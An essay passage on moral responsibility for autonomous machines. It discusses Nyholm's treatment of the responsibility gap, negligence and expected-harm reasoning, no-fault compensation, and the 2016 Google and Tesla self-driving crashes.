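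The comparison fits the cars of 2017 better than it fits the travel assistant, which can discuss criticism of its bookings. But if the adult had taken a clever 15-year-old who could argue about the ethics of robbery, the teenager might deserve some blame, and the adult would deserve just as much as before. So Nyholm's conclusion about the people in charge holds even if the machine becomes better at responding to criticism of its actions.

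Deciding *which* people are in charge is often harder. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start it, take over or stop it, and whose preferences it follows. He would also ask who is best placed to observe its behaviour and who understands, at least in broad terms, how it works. Owning the machine, or having a role in the organisation that runs it, can matter too. Suppose a bakery hired the delivery robot and chose the address, while the robot's company set its speed and could stop it remotely. The company would then be the answer to most of these questions. The builder's knowledge of the mechanism is one consideration among several, and Nyholm doesn't require it to be detailed.

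### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* for machines that learn. If the builder could neither predict nor control what such a machine did, it seems unfair to blame her. The machine can't be held responsible either, so there may be nobody to blame.

Nyholm discusses Robert Sparrow's version of this argument, which is about autonomous weapons. Sparrow says that the programmers can't be responsible, because they can't fully control or predict what the weapon will do. The officers who send it out can't be responsible either, because their orders don't fully determine its actions. He says the weapon acts for its own reasons, but punishing it would make no sense because it can't suffer.

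So far, the builder's knowledge of the machine has seemed to be a reason for her to doubt that it chooses, but when it comes to responsibility, she seems to know too little about what it will do to be blamed for it. She can't easily use both arguments about the same robot. If she says that its act was really hers because she understands and designed everything in it, she can't also say that nobody could have expected it.

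Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anybody. Suppose a man uses equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that he can't predict it. If it hurts somebody, he is responsible because he chose to use it. Nyholm thinks there could be a responsibility gap only if the machine were an independent agent, and he denies that cars and military robots are independent of the people who direct them. There might be a gap if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of thin air, or if people lost control of a machine and couldn't stop it.

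Independence doesn't always create a gap in responsibility. A chimpanzee is much more independent than a self-driving car, since it has its own aims and nobody directs it, yet we still blame the keeper who left the gate open. Similarly, if people lose control of a machine, whether they are to blame depends partly on how they lost it. Someone who released it without any means of stopping it can't escape blame by pointing out that she couldn't stop it.

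### What the builder should have known

People often blame others for harm they didn't foresee. To decide whether somebody was *negligent*, we ask what a reasonably careful person in their position would have known and done. So even if the engineer had no idea the robot would use the pavement, she may still have been negligent.

Perhaps the delivery records came partly from cyclists, who often ride on the pavement when the traffic stops. A careful engineer would have checked for this. Or perhaps the engineer never tested the robot on a blocked street. Suppose a week of such tests would have cost £20,000 and revealed the problem. Without them, she should have expected a 1 in 50 chance of injuries costing £2 million, including medical bills and pain. The expected harm is 0.02 × £2,000,000 = £40,000, twice the cost of the tests, so skipping them was careless. If the chance had been 1 in 1,000,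 the expected harm would have been only £2,000, and she would have a better defence. Real estimates are much less certain than these, and some people will object to putting a price on a broken wrist at all.

The responsibility gap looks wider than it is because "she couldn't have predicted it" can refer to a particular act or to a kind of act. The engineer could have predicted that a robot trained to deliver quickly would sometimes take short cuts close to people, even though she couldn't have predicted that it would mount the kerb outside number 14 at 8:52 on a particular Tuesday. Similarly, a dog owner doesn't know whom his dog will bite, or when, but if it has snapped at three children, he knows enough to keep it on a lead.

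The engineer may also be ignorant because of a choice she made. Her first robot used a formula that could only choose between two streets, so she could be sure it would stay off the pavement. She then replaced the formula with a network she can't read. Developers can explain only part of what such networks do, which is a reason for her to limit the robot's speed near people and give it a stop button. If she can't make the robot reasonably safe, she should keep it out of streets full of children.

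When a builder takes every sensible precaution and the machine still hurts someone, perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a healthy tree falls on a parked car. The injured person can still receive compensation, because people can arrange payment without finding anyone at fault. Nyholm describes such a proposal for self-driving cars by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. They argue that all users should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all users create the same risk and only luck determines whose car hits somebody. If 10,000 owners had five accidents a year between them, and each accident cost £40,000, every owner would pay £20 a year.

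Money may not satisfy the victim. John Danaher describes a *retribution gap*, in which people who have suffered harm want somebody to punish but there may be no suitable person. This is a problem for a legal system that needs public support, but the wish to punish somebody doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment. That wish may also tempt a company to promote the idea that its robot has free will, so that the public directs its anger at the robot.

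### Two crashes in 2016

Nyholm begins his paper with two accidents, after which the companies involved gave very different answers about who was responsible. On Valentine's Day 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, but nobody was hurt. Google had blamed human drivers for all earlier collisions, but this time it said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." It promised to improve how its software predicted the behavior of buses and other large vehicles.

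In May 2016, a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. The company expressed sympathy but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". It also promised to make its sensors better at detecting moving objects in strong sunlight.

In Nyholm's simplified version of the Tesla case, the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over if necessary. He finds it reasonable to hold that person responsible, as Tesla did. In his simplified version of the Google case, the makers monitor the car and update it until it drives as they think it should, and he holds them responsible. But Tesla also updated its cars, so if the power to correct the car's driving makes Google's engineers responsible, it should count against Tesla's engineers as well.

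Tesla also assumes in its statement that the customer could have stepped in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt this for automated cars in general. They argue that because accidents are so rare, we can't fairly expect people to pay enough attention to take over in time. A man who has had nothing to do for 200 journeys is unlikely to be ready to take over on the next one. On Delarivière's view, both he and the company might be to blame, he for not watching the road and the company for relying on him to watch it.

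To judge what the companies said, we need to know who was supervising the car, who could correct it, and what a careful maker would have tested, but not whether either car had free will. Even if Google's car met List's three conditions, Google would still have put it on the road, and the car's software would still have needed the update. If the car could also understand why it was wrong to hit the bus, and drive better for that reason, we might blame the car too, but the bus company would presumably still expect Google to pay.
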